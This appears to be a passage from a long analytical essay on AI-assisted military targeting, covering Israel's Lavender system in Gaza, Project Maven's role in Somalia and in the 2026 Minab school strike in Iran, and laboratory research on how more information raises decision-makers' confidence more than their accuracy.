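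Alerts that a suspect had come home could go out of date too. In mid-November the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

Some officers thought the software had improved their judgment. B. had lost people on 7 October, like everyone around him, and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about individual names, but the list probably let officers carry out many more strikes.

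### Leaked data and the argument about intent

The database that journalists obtained in 2025 gives a rough measure of the outcome. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 named militants, including 1,570 "probably dead". Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so +972 Magazine calculated that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. Intelligence sources cautioned that the database leaves out fighters whom nobody could identify by name, and including them would lower the percentage. The ministry's count probably misses many of the dead, which could raise the percentage. The army did not dispute the figures when +972 first asked, but three weeks later it told the Guardian that they were incorrect, without explaining why.

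These numbers cover the whole war, including ground fighting, and cannot be used to calculate Lavender's error rate. If an army correctly identified every target but killed each one at home with ten civilian relatives, civilians would still make up more than 80% of the dead. The database offers some support for the size of Lavender's list, since 37,000 names is not implausible if Gaza had more than 47,000 militants. But the database relies on the groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify.

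In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The filmmakers emphasize human choices, calling the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act" (Abraham and Szor, *'NAZA'*, 2026).

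Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the leaders already intended mass killing and that artificial intelligence gave them the means. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied, and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

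If the account is accurate, it also gives a reason to doubt that Gaza would have been much safer without the software, because Netanyahu wanted more bombing whether or not the army had a list of targets. Without a list, the bombing might have been less selective. But Halevi's answer suggests that the army still required approved targets. Without a fast way to meet that requirement, commanders would have had to drop it openly or carry out fewer strikes. So Ben Daniel is probably right that the software mattered partly because it gave each strike a target that officers could approve.

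Other scholarship also treats the tool and the policy as parts of one system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) attributes Lavender's effects to the combination of linked military data, loose definitions of a target and a 10% error margin. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets, because the second kind may let people hand over the decision about who lives or dies. B.'s description of his own part fits that concern: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

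People still made the most important decisions. They chose whose data to train Lavender on, where to set the score threshold, and how many relatives could be killed with each suspect. The army could settle much of the remaining dispute by releasing, for each strike, the target's score, the evidence an analyst checked, and the number of civilians officers expected to kill.

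## Project Maven and the Minab school strike of 2026

Some of the mistaken targets in Gaza came from Lavender's own scores, but in Iran, American officers ran a program called the Maven Smart System on a target list that already contained a mistake. A database recorded a building in the southern town of Minab as part of a naval base, although it had been an elementary school for years. The officers used the program to prepare targets for 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. That day, two American missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People who know about the investigation disagree over whether the program contributed to the deaths, made no difference, or could have prevented them.

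### What Maven does

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using artificial intelligence in targeting. One half is computer vision software that picks out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video and satellite images. Engineers train the software on large collections of footage and then run it on live video from a war. The other half is the Maven Smart System, a decision support system from the data company Palantir that shows drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one display. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Google was the programme's first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests about its work on targeting. Palantir then stepped in.

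Officers can plan a strike in the Smart System by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. The system can suggest targets and help staff decide which to hit first and with which weapon, but a person still approves each strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) reports that the system also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

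Maven's computer vision can miss a truck or label a shadow as one. Its Smart System can mislead an officer even when it displays every record correctly, if one of those records is false.

The best-known accuracy figures apply only to the computer vision. The journalist Katrina Manson reported in her book *Project Maven* (2026) that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. American forces began using Maven in the field in December 2017, so these figures describe software that is about nine years old. They don't show how well the current models work, and they would have had no bearing on Minab, because the target there was a building that had been on file for years.

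### The vehicle near Barisha

On the night of the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, most surveillance aircraft were watching his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was travelling home with two friends from work at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends and tore off Barakat's right arm. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

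Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but it could not show the commander who was inside. Without the detection, the three men would probably have driven on unnoticed. The attack is one example of how wider coverage can add harmless objects to a commander's view, each of which he has to judge in the middle of a raid. Manson's account, as Shabibi relays it, does not include what else the commander knew about the vehicle, so the detection may have been only one of his reasons for firing.

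### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces fighting the armed group Al Shabaab. The engineers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, and Manson wrote that mistakes there carried less operational risk. That may have made Somalia a convenient place to try new software, but it also meant fewer people were watching for errors.

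Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. In November 2026 it compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts. The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from these counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
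| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Roughly two-thirds of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and one-third from deadlier ones, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate per strike. The evidence that strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak, because the rise from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five) could easily have arisen by chance.

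Maven's designers wanted more strikes, since they meant it to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the rules for strikes changed too. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not hurt civilians. His administration also let less senior commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so the comparison mixes their effect with Maven's. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software.

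Shabibi acknowledges most of these difficulties. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the Intercept version of the study, he argues that there is no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but the same counts do not show that Maven increased harm either. They do make the more optimistic claims somewhat less plausible. If Maven had halved the number of civilians killed per strike, the other changes would have had to multiply it by about 2.6 to produce the recorded rise. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply they published contained no figures.

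### A school on a target list

The school building in Minab once belonged to a base of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had cut it off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. Amnesty International dated the dividing wall to the same years (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

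In 2019, at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but never updated its database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, known as MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Federal auditors at the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

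The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with discovering the note, while Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, credits a Bloomberg article of June 2026. These are probably the same report, because The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times story includes a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave to Bloomberg.

The imagery was old, like the label. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used images that were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the wall, pitch and playground markings had appeared. Their age alone would then not explain the error, because anyone looking for a school could have recognized one. Albergotti's sources called the changes subtle and thought reviewers had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared newer images with older ones.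 Either way, staff seem to have given the database label more weight than the building's appearance.

### From the database to the missile

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied a code that labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the target's coordinates. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against fresh imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been among the Defense Intelligence Agency's top priorities, which were Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Once Trump made the navy a major target, officers depended on records that the agency had had little reason to maintain.

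Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, but if they are right, the commanders knew that many entries on the list might be wrong, though they did not know that this building was a school.

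There were two later chances to catch the mistake. The first was target vetting, but American doctrine makes this check of the intelligence optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, though The Decoder's summary leaves it unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The second chance was a final review by people, normally 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who see something odd can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had done so. Because the software looks for changes only after a reviewer becomes suspicious, this procedure gives little protection when nothing about a building looks odd.

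Staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day, according to the Bloomberg investigation that Torpey describes.

### The strike and the death toll

The school was trying to close when the missiles hit. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Many parents said the strike came 30 minutes or less after the first call. The first missile struck between about 11:16 and 11:20 a.m. A teacher in the yard with her preschoolers recalled a second one less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that part of the building. Some Iranian officials counted three strikes.

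Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and identified all of them by name. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger. Most of the adults were teachers, and several were parents. At least 95 other people were wounded. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Most other figures are higher because they date from the first weeks. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, used a figure of at least 175 in March. The explosions damaged about 40% of the bodies too badly for them to be identified at first. After DNA testing, the prosecutor in Minab lowered the official count from 168 to 156 on 9 April, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars does not accept a government's list without independent confirmation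 of each name, and its own earlier minimum was 152. Its present count closely matches the prosecutor's, which is good evidence that the true number is near 157, the figure United Nations investigators also gave.

### Three accounts of the software's part

Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March, less than two weeks after the strike, thought it unlikely that AI models or other data programs were to blame, a possibility investigators had examined. They called the strike a common, if sometimes devastating, human error. The newspaper compared it with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified this. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance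 had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. Maven did not exist in 1999, so human analysts can make this kind of mistake without it.

A week later, Albergotti's sources went further and blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. The sources included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because it can take in far more information than the existing human system. A closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

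In September Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Torpey's summary lists three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images, and too much reliance on Maven by some people at Central Command. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

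All the accounts trace the error to a false record that people had failed to correct, but they differ about what happened next. The later account deserves more weight on that point because its sources were involved in the review and had months of interviews to draw on, while the March officials called the findings preliminary. Still, nobody outside the government can check Bloomberg's sources against the report. Some officials may prefer to blame a contractor's program, and others may want to avoid blaming it, since several former senior officers now work for Palantir.

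Bloomberg's officials describe something close to automation bias. It also resembles the mode confusion aboard the Vincennes, because some of Maven's users thought it was checking the records when it was only arranging them. A target that came through the system without a warning would have looked safer to them than the same target on a paper list, even though the system had not checked it.

Retired General David Petraeus, who had commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, and nobody has seriously claimed that Maven launched the missiles. The dispute is over what the person who decided believed about the target, and how much of that belief came from the software.

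### Speed, stale data and missing staff

American forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmations. But speed is only part of the explanation, because the school, unlike a missile heading for a Patriot battery, did not require a decision that day. A fixed building of this kind is a "deliberate" target, which planners select well in advance, and Central Command probably had the compound on a list that went back decades. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and its commanders accepted that they would have less time.

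Speed also mattered because the strike came while the school was sending its pupils home after the war started. If a slower targeting process had delayed the strike by a day, the same false record would probably have led to the destruction of an almost empty school. Maven helped make an opening day of 1,000 targets possible, so it may have contributed to the deaths even if every recommendation followed correctly from the data. But a naval base was a high priority, and planners with a shorter list might still have scheduled it for the first morning.

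The Pentagon had also cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Teams across the department had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had also declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts. He also saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

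| Possible cause | Main evidence | Whether removing it would have saved the school |
|---|---|---|
| False entry in the target database | Preliminary findings and satellite images | Almost certainly, because a site identified as a school comes off the list |
| Bypassed warnings about old data | Cohen's anonymous sources | Probably, if commanders had then ordered fresh checks |
| Speed of the opening assault | More than 1,000 targets in a day | Possibly, though planners had had years to check |
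| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | Figures in Bloomberg's report | Possibly, if a larger team had looked at this site |
| Over-reliance on Maven | Officials involved in the unreleased review | Possibly, if users had done the checks themselves |

The false entry is the best-supported cause and the only one whose absence would very likely have prevented the strike. The other causes were not necessarily minor. Any large database contains errors, and a force that knows this needs people to check for them before it fires. The decision to bypass the warnings seems the most serious of the later failures, because it removed the reason for anyone to check. The staff cuts then left very few people who might have checked anyway.

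Maven's contribution is harder to judge. Without Maven, Central Command's officers would have seen the same false label in the same database, and they might have spent the extra hours on the same paperwork. But they would have had more reason to check the records themselves if they knew that no program was doing it for them. The software probably made an existing weakness somewhat more dangerous, though there is no good evidence that it created one.

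### Whether AI would have caught the mistake

The claim that better technology would have saved the school is stronger here than in most of the earlier cases, because the missing information is easy to identify. The website, the map listing and the satellite images had been available for years, so a program would have had time to find them. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review.

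It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the flag. Commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings that their data were out of date, and could have bypassed this one too. A flag naming a particular school is much harder to ignore than a general warning about old records, but only if someone has time to read it.

An invented example shows how the software and the staff depend on each other. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, ten of which are civilian sites, and checking one properly takes half an hour. Checking them all would take 500 hours. Now suppose a program flags nine of the ten civilian sites and 5% of the other targets. That makes about 59 flags, which would take about 30 hours to check. Ten people could do this in three hours, while one person would need almost four working days. A Central Command team of the old size could have checked every flag in one morning, even on the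 day before the war. The single remaining official, faced with a deadline, would have had to skip most of the flags or clear them at a glance, like the officers in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name.

The same program would also have missed one civilian site in ten, and nobody would have had a special reason to check that one. Large language models can also introduce false facts. Torpey notes that in the week of Bloomberg's report, another story described a special operations analyst who relied on a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship. American forces nearly boarded the ship. A tool that searches for signs of a school is safer than one that proposes targets, because its false alarms waste time rather than kill people, and that is a good reason to use AI to remove targets before using it to add them.

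### The unpublished report and the law

Some Pentagon personnel realised within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Within a week, two routine damage assessments also indicated an American strike. Trump nevertheless told reporters in March that he believed Iran had done it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

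A general from outside Central Command investigated and submitted his findings in April, and Central Command then kept them. By early July nobody had ordered the third and fullest stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One of them linked it to events a year earlier, when the administration dismissed the agency's director after its assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's public claims. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many people.

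Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Whatever the motive, this secrecy kept from those commanders information that might have helped them avoid a similar mistake.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven played. In July, lawmakers also demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of early December, the Pentagon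 does not appear to have published it.

The fullest public judgment so far is the September report of the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the Americans had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". It also said they had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report, and a senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

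That answer does not address the mission's argument, which rests on recklessness rather than a wish to kill children. Recklessness is a lower standard than intent, which Central Command had stressed after the Kunduz strike. It depends on what the commanders knew about the risk, so the bypassed warnings would be important evidence. The reliance on Maven could weigh against a finding of recklessness, since an officer who honestly believed that the software had checked the records would have been less aware of the danger. It could also support such a finding against commanders who let people use a targeting system without teaching them what it did. The unpublished interviews presumably contain much of the evidence on both points.

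By the end of March, others had reached similar but more cautious positions. The International Commission of Jurists and Human Rights Watch (2026) both called for an investigation of a potential war crime, and Human Rights Watch added that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. In November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined whether the available evidence shows a violation of the law of war in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

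### More AI after the strike

The military has responded by adding checks, many of them automated. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building's use is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

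These changes are sensible and address the actual error. They give Maven roughly the function that some users wrongly believed it had in February. Palantir was able to add it within seven months, which suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for it before the war.

The new checks also make it more reasonable to trust the system. An officer who knows that Maven looks for schools may take a missing flag to mean there is no school, much as the Gettysburg's crew misread a missing IFF reply. But where few people post on the internet and analysts have little recent imagery, a flag may be missing because the program had little data to compare. A display that distinguished "checked, nothing found" from "nothing to check against" would reduce this risk.

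None of the reports mentions a decision to rebuild the civilian-protection teams. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon has decided to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme across the armed forces. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments were discussing at the United Nations in November, would not restrict Maven, because the UN's definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it.

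Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a school, the officers planning that day's strikes can take the building off their list, but the false entry stays in the database until someone changes it by hand. The analyst who spotted the changes at Minab in 2019 gave a correct warning, but nobody changed the entry.

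## Experiments on whether more information improves decisions

The team that followed a white Toyota through Kabul for eight hours became more confident in its mistaken judgment as it watched. Nobody can rerun that day with less video, but psychologists can run a similar test in a laboratory. They give people a few facts, ask for a judgment, then add more facts and ask again. Most participants in the early experiments were experts in subjects unrelated to war. Extra facts made them more confident but hardly more accurate.

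### Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp tested his suspicion that psychologists who read more about a patient feel they know him better, whether or not they do. He divided a file on one fairly normal man into four parts, each covering a period of the man's life. After each part, 32 readers, from students to experienced clinicians, answered 25 questions about his personality and rated their confidence. Their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Guessing would have scored 20%, since each question had five possible answers. The file may not have contained the answers, in which case more reading could not have helped, but the readers wrongly believed that it had.

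Paul Slovic studied information overload in horse racing because handicappers, who predict race results, combine large amounts of numerical data. He described the experiment in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter from a CIA book on analysis, describes the procedure. Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as its jockey's record and the days since its last race. Each man picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want. He then predicted the top five horses, in order, for each of 40 past races, without knowing which races they were. He judged every race four times, with more of his chosen facts each time.

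In ten-horse races, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time at every stage, according to Collins in *Additional information*. Their confidence started at 19%, which was about right, and ended above 30%. Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), a blog post that reprints part of the talk, includes Slovic's finding that handicappers who judged a race twice changed their rankings more when they had more information. Three of the eight men became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed the same. But each man would have picked only about seven winners in 40 races, and luck could easily have changed that by two or three.

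Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found the same pattern in three studies, reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*. In one, college football experts predicted the winners of games from six measures of each team's performance, without the teams' names. They then received six more measures at a time, up to 30. The psychologist Art Markman describes the results in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011).

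| Who judged | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of a case file | One part, then all four | 26%, then 28% | 33%, then 53% |
| Race handicappers | 5 facts, then 40 | 17% both times | 19%, then over 30% |
| Football experts | 6 measures, then 30 | 63%, then 67% | 68%, then 79% |

The football experts did gain four percentage points of accuracy. Someone who had to bet on every game would have been right to look at all 30 measures, as Good's theorem predicts. The extra confidence is harmful when people use it to decide whether to act at all. If a rule allowed bets only at 75% confidence or more, the average expert would not have bet with six measures but would have bet with 30, and lost one time in three. A rule that lets a commander fire once he is confident enough works the same way.

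Tsai and colleagues think that people fail to allow for their own limited ability to use extra facts. The CIA chapter describes other experiments that support this, in which stock analysts and other experts explained how they had reached their forecasts. Statistical models of the forecasts described the experts' reasoning more accurately than their own explanations did. The experts believed they had weighed many factors, but a few factors had determined most of their answers.

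### Irrelevant facts and repeated facts

Some kinds of extra information can make predictions less accurate. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict basketball games from statistics. Those who also knew the teams' names relied less on the statistics and predicted less accurately, but felt more confident. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped. *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, an earlier study of basketball predictions and general-knowledge questions, found that a plainly irrelevant cue also raised confidence and made people's stated probabilities less reliable.

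Irrelevant facts can also weaken good evidence. Suppose an analyst sees a child beside a vehicle and then reads ten neutral remarks about the vehicle's colour, speed and route. The sighting is as informative as before, but people tend to average their impressions when they should add them up, so each remark may make the child seem less important. Richard Nisbett and his colleagues named this the dilution effect in 1981. It makes people less sure, whereas the team names made them surer, so irrelevant information does not always affect a decision to fire in the same way.

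Other facts are relevant but largely repeat what people already know. A horse's prize money, recent finishing positions and share of races won all partly measure how fast it runs. Suppose *n* facts each have a correlation *r* with the result and a correlation ρ with one another. The share of the variation in results that a perfect statistician could explain from them is:

R² = *n r*² / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

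With invented values of 0.3 for *r* and 0.5 for ρ, five facts explain 15% of the variation and 40 facts explain just under 18%. Adding more facts of this kind could never raise the figure above 18%. A person who mistook the facts for independent ones would think each explained 9% and ten explained 90%. This is a milder form of the double counting that happens when one report reaches a commander by three routes, and it is harder to notice because the facts really are different.

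The CIA chapter turns this into advice for analysts. Most of what they receive is more detail about things they have already considered, or facts about things that matter little. This material raises confidence because the conclusion seems to rest on so much data, but accuracy depends on knowing the few facts that matter and how they fit together. In Uruzgan, hours of video of the travellers mostly added detail, while the sergeant's measurement of the convoy's distance was one of the facts that mattered. The chapter also cites research on medical diagnosis in which students who stressed collecting data thoroughly were less accurate than average. Forming explicit hypotheses seems to have helped doctors search more usefully.

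### Time pressure and message traffic

Time pressure does not seem to have played a part in any of these experiments, so it cannot explain the overconfidence. Simulations of military command do add time pressure. In one, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory moved four units around a map to capture targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and the player received one, five or nine reports of its position. Half the reports were correct and the rest were off by one square, so a player who combined several could often work out the target's exact position.

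Players took 19 seconds on average to capture a target with one report and 21 seconds with five or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with five reports than with one. The extra reports therefore contained useful information, but the players could not use it while new targets kept appearing.

In a follow-up, 28 pairs of students divided the work, with one reading the intelligence and the other moving the units. In some pairs, both students could see everything, while in others each saw only what their own job required. The pairs who shared everything were no faster, rated their grasp of the situation lower (3.0 against 3.3 out of 4) and trusted each other less (3.4 against 3.8). How the display labelled their two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%, mattered more. Pairs took 11 seconds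 per target when the labels were correct, 13 seconds with no labels, and 17 seconds when the labels were reversed. A crew with a false idea of how often airliners fail to answer an IFF query has the same problem as the pairs with reversed labels.

Messages can also distract people from their main job. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, tested 42 Navy personnel on a simulator for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight while they answered questions in a chat window. She had told them repeatedly that the chat was their least important task, but many answered it first even when a missile urgently needed a new target. People who were still replying ten seconds after such an alert tended to score lower overall, but the correlation of −0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Cummings called the analysis exploratory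 because she had not planned it. Weaker operators may have turned to the chat because it was easier, which could also explain the correlation.

*Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control* (Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2012) describes a chat experiment at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in which researchers varied the total flow of messages but kept the flow addressed to each participant constant. The total flow still affected performance on some tasks, even when the extra messages were irrelevant to the participant.

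Software can hold messages back until a person is less busy. When researchers tried such a system with overloaded foot soldiers, the soldiers did better at their main task but knew less about everything else. For example, the software might hold back a report that the vehicles have turned away.

### The overload curve

Textbook accounts of overload often show an inverted U, in which performance improves with more information or work up to a point and then falls. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan draw one in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* and trace it to Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 research on how the strength of electric shocks affected learning in mice. Later writers replaced shock strength with arousal, and then with workload.

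Some evidence supports the falling side of the curve. Operators of the Tomahawk simulator performed worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, whether new targets arrived every two minutes or every four. Air traffic controllers also did markedly worse with more than about 16 aircraft. But more missiles mean more work as well as more information, so these results don't isolate the effect of information. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of overload on objectively measured situation awareness "has been elusive".

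An experiment can show an inverted U only if it tests at least three amounts of information and performance is best at a middle one. The handicappers' accuracy was flat across four amounts, the football experts' accuracy rose slightly across five, and the map players' speed hardly changed across three. These results look more like a plateau than a peak. In another laboratory experiment, on command-centre work, more detailed information was associated with better performance even at very high workload, though it may also have encouraged micromanagement.

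Research on consumer choice gives another reason for caution about claims of overload. Some well-known experiments suggested that people choose less readily, or less happily, when they have too many products to choose from. In 2010 Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, although results varied widely. Choosing a product has little in common with identifying an aircraft, but many people had taken this overload effect for granted.

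Even the standard real-world example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, is mixed. Operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time and fixed on wrong explanations, but they lacked the one reading that would have corrected them, the amount of coolant in the reactor core. Cummings and colleagues also note that no instrument showed it.

### When more information helped

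In a contest lasting several years, volunteers forecast events in world politics and updated their forecasts as news arrived. Their accuracy improved, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. They were overconfident by only 3 percentage points, and by 1 point after training and working in teams. They also regularly learned whether they had been right. The CIA chapter points out that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback of this kind. Analysts who watch a convoy or a car get even less when nobody investigates the strike.

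An experiment published in 1986 found that overconfidence fell as information increased. Participants gave a range of likely values, and those with more information gave wider ranges and better predictions. In *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013), people who chose to gather more information made more accurate estimates. This is weaker evidence that sending people more data helps, because careful people may be better at both searching and judging.

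Experts may need less information to decide well. Drews, Siebeneck and Cova (2015) gave incident commanders simulated wildfires and no time limit, and asked what the public should do to stay safe. Commanders with more expertise looked up less information than the others and made equally good decisions. Their experience had presumably taught them which facts mattered, so the result doesn't mean that novices should look at less.

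Several experiments suggest that the quality and arrangement of information matter more than its quantity. Ockerman and colleagues describe one in which a six-person team planned long-range strikes using data that varied in consistency, timeliness and relevance. The team made more accurate decisions when the data were more consistent and timely, but this result is preliminary because there was only one team. In the chat experiment, three features each improved at least one task, but not all of them: a separate list of messages that needed an answer, links from messages to objects on the map, and a single window for all the chat rooms. Professional emergency responders understood a situation worst when they received raw reports with no summary and no central coordinator. The Navy applied the same principle in its TADMUS displays, which it designed after the Vincennes shootdown.

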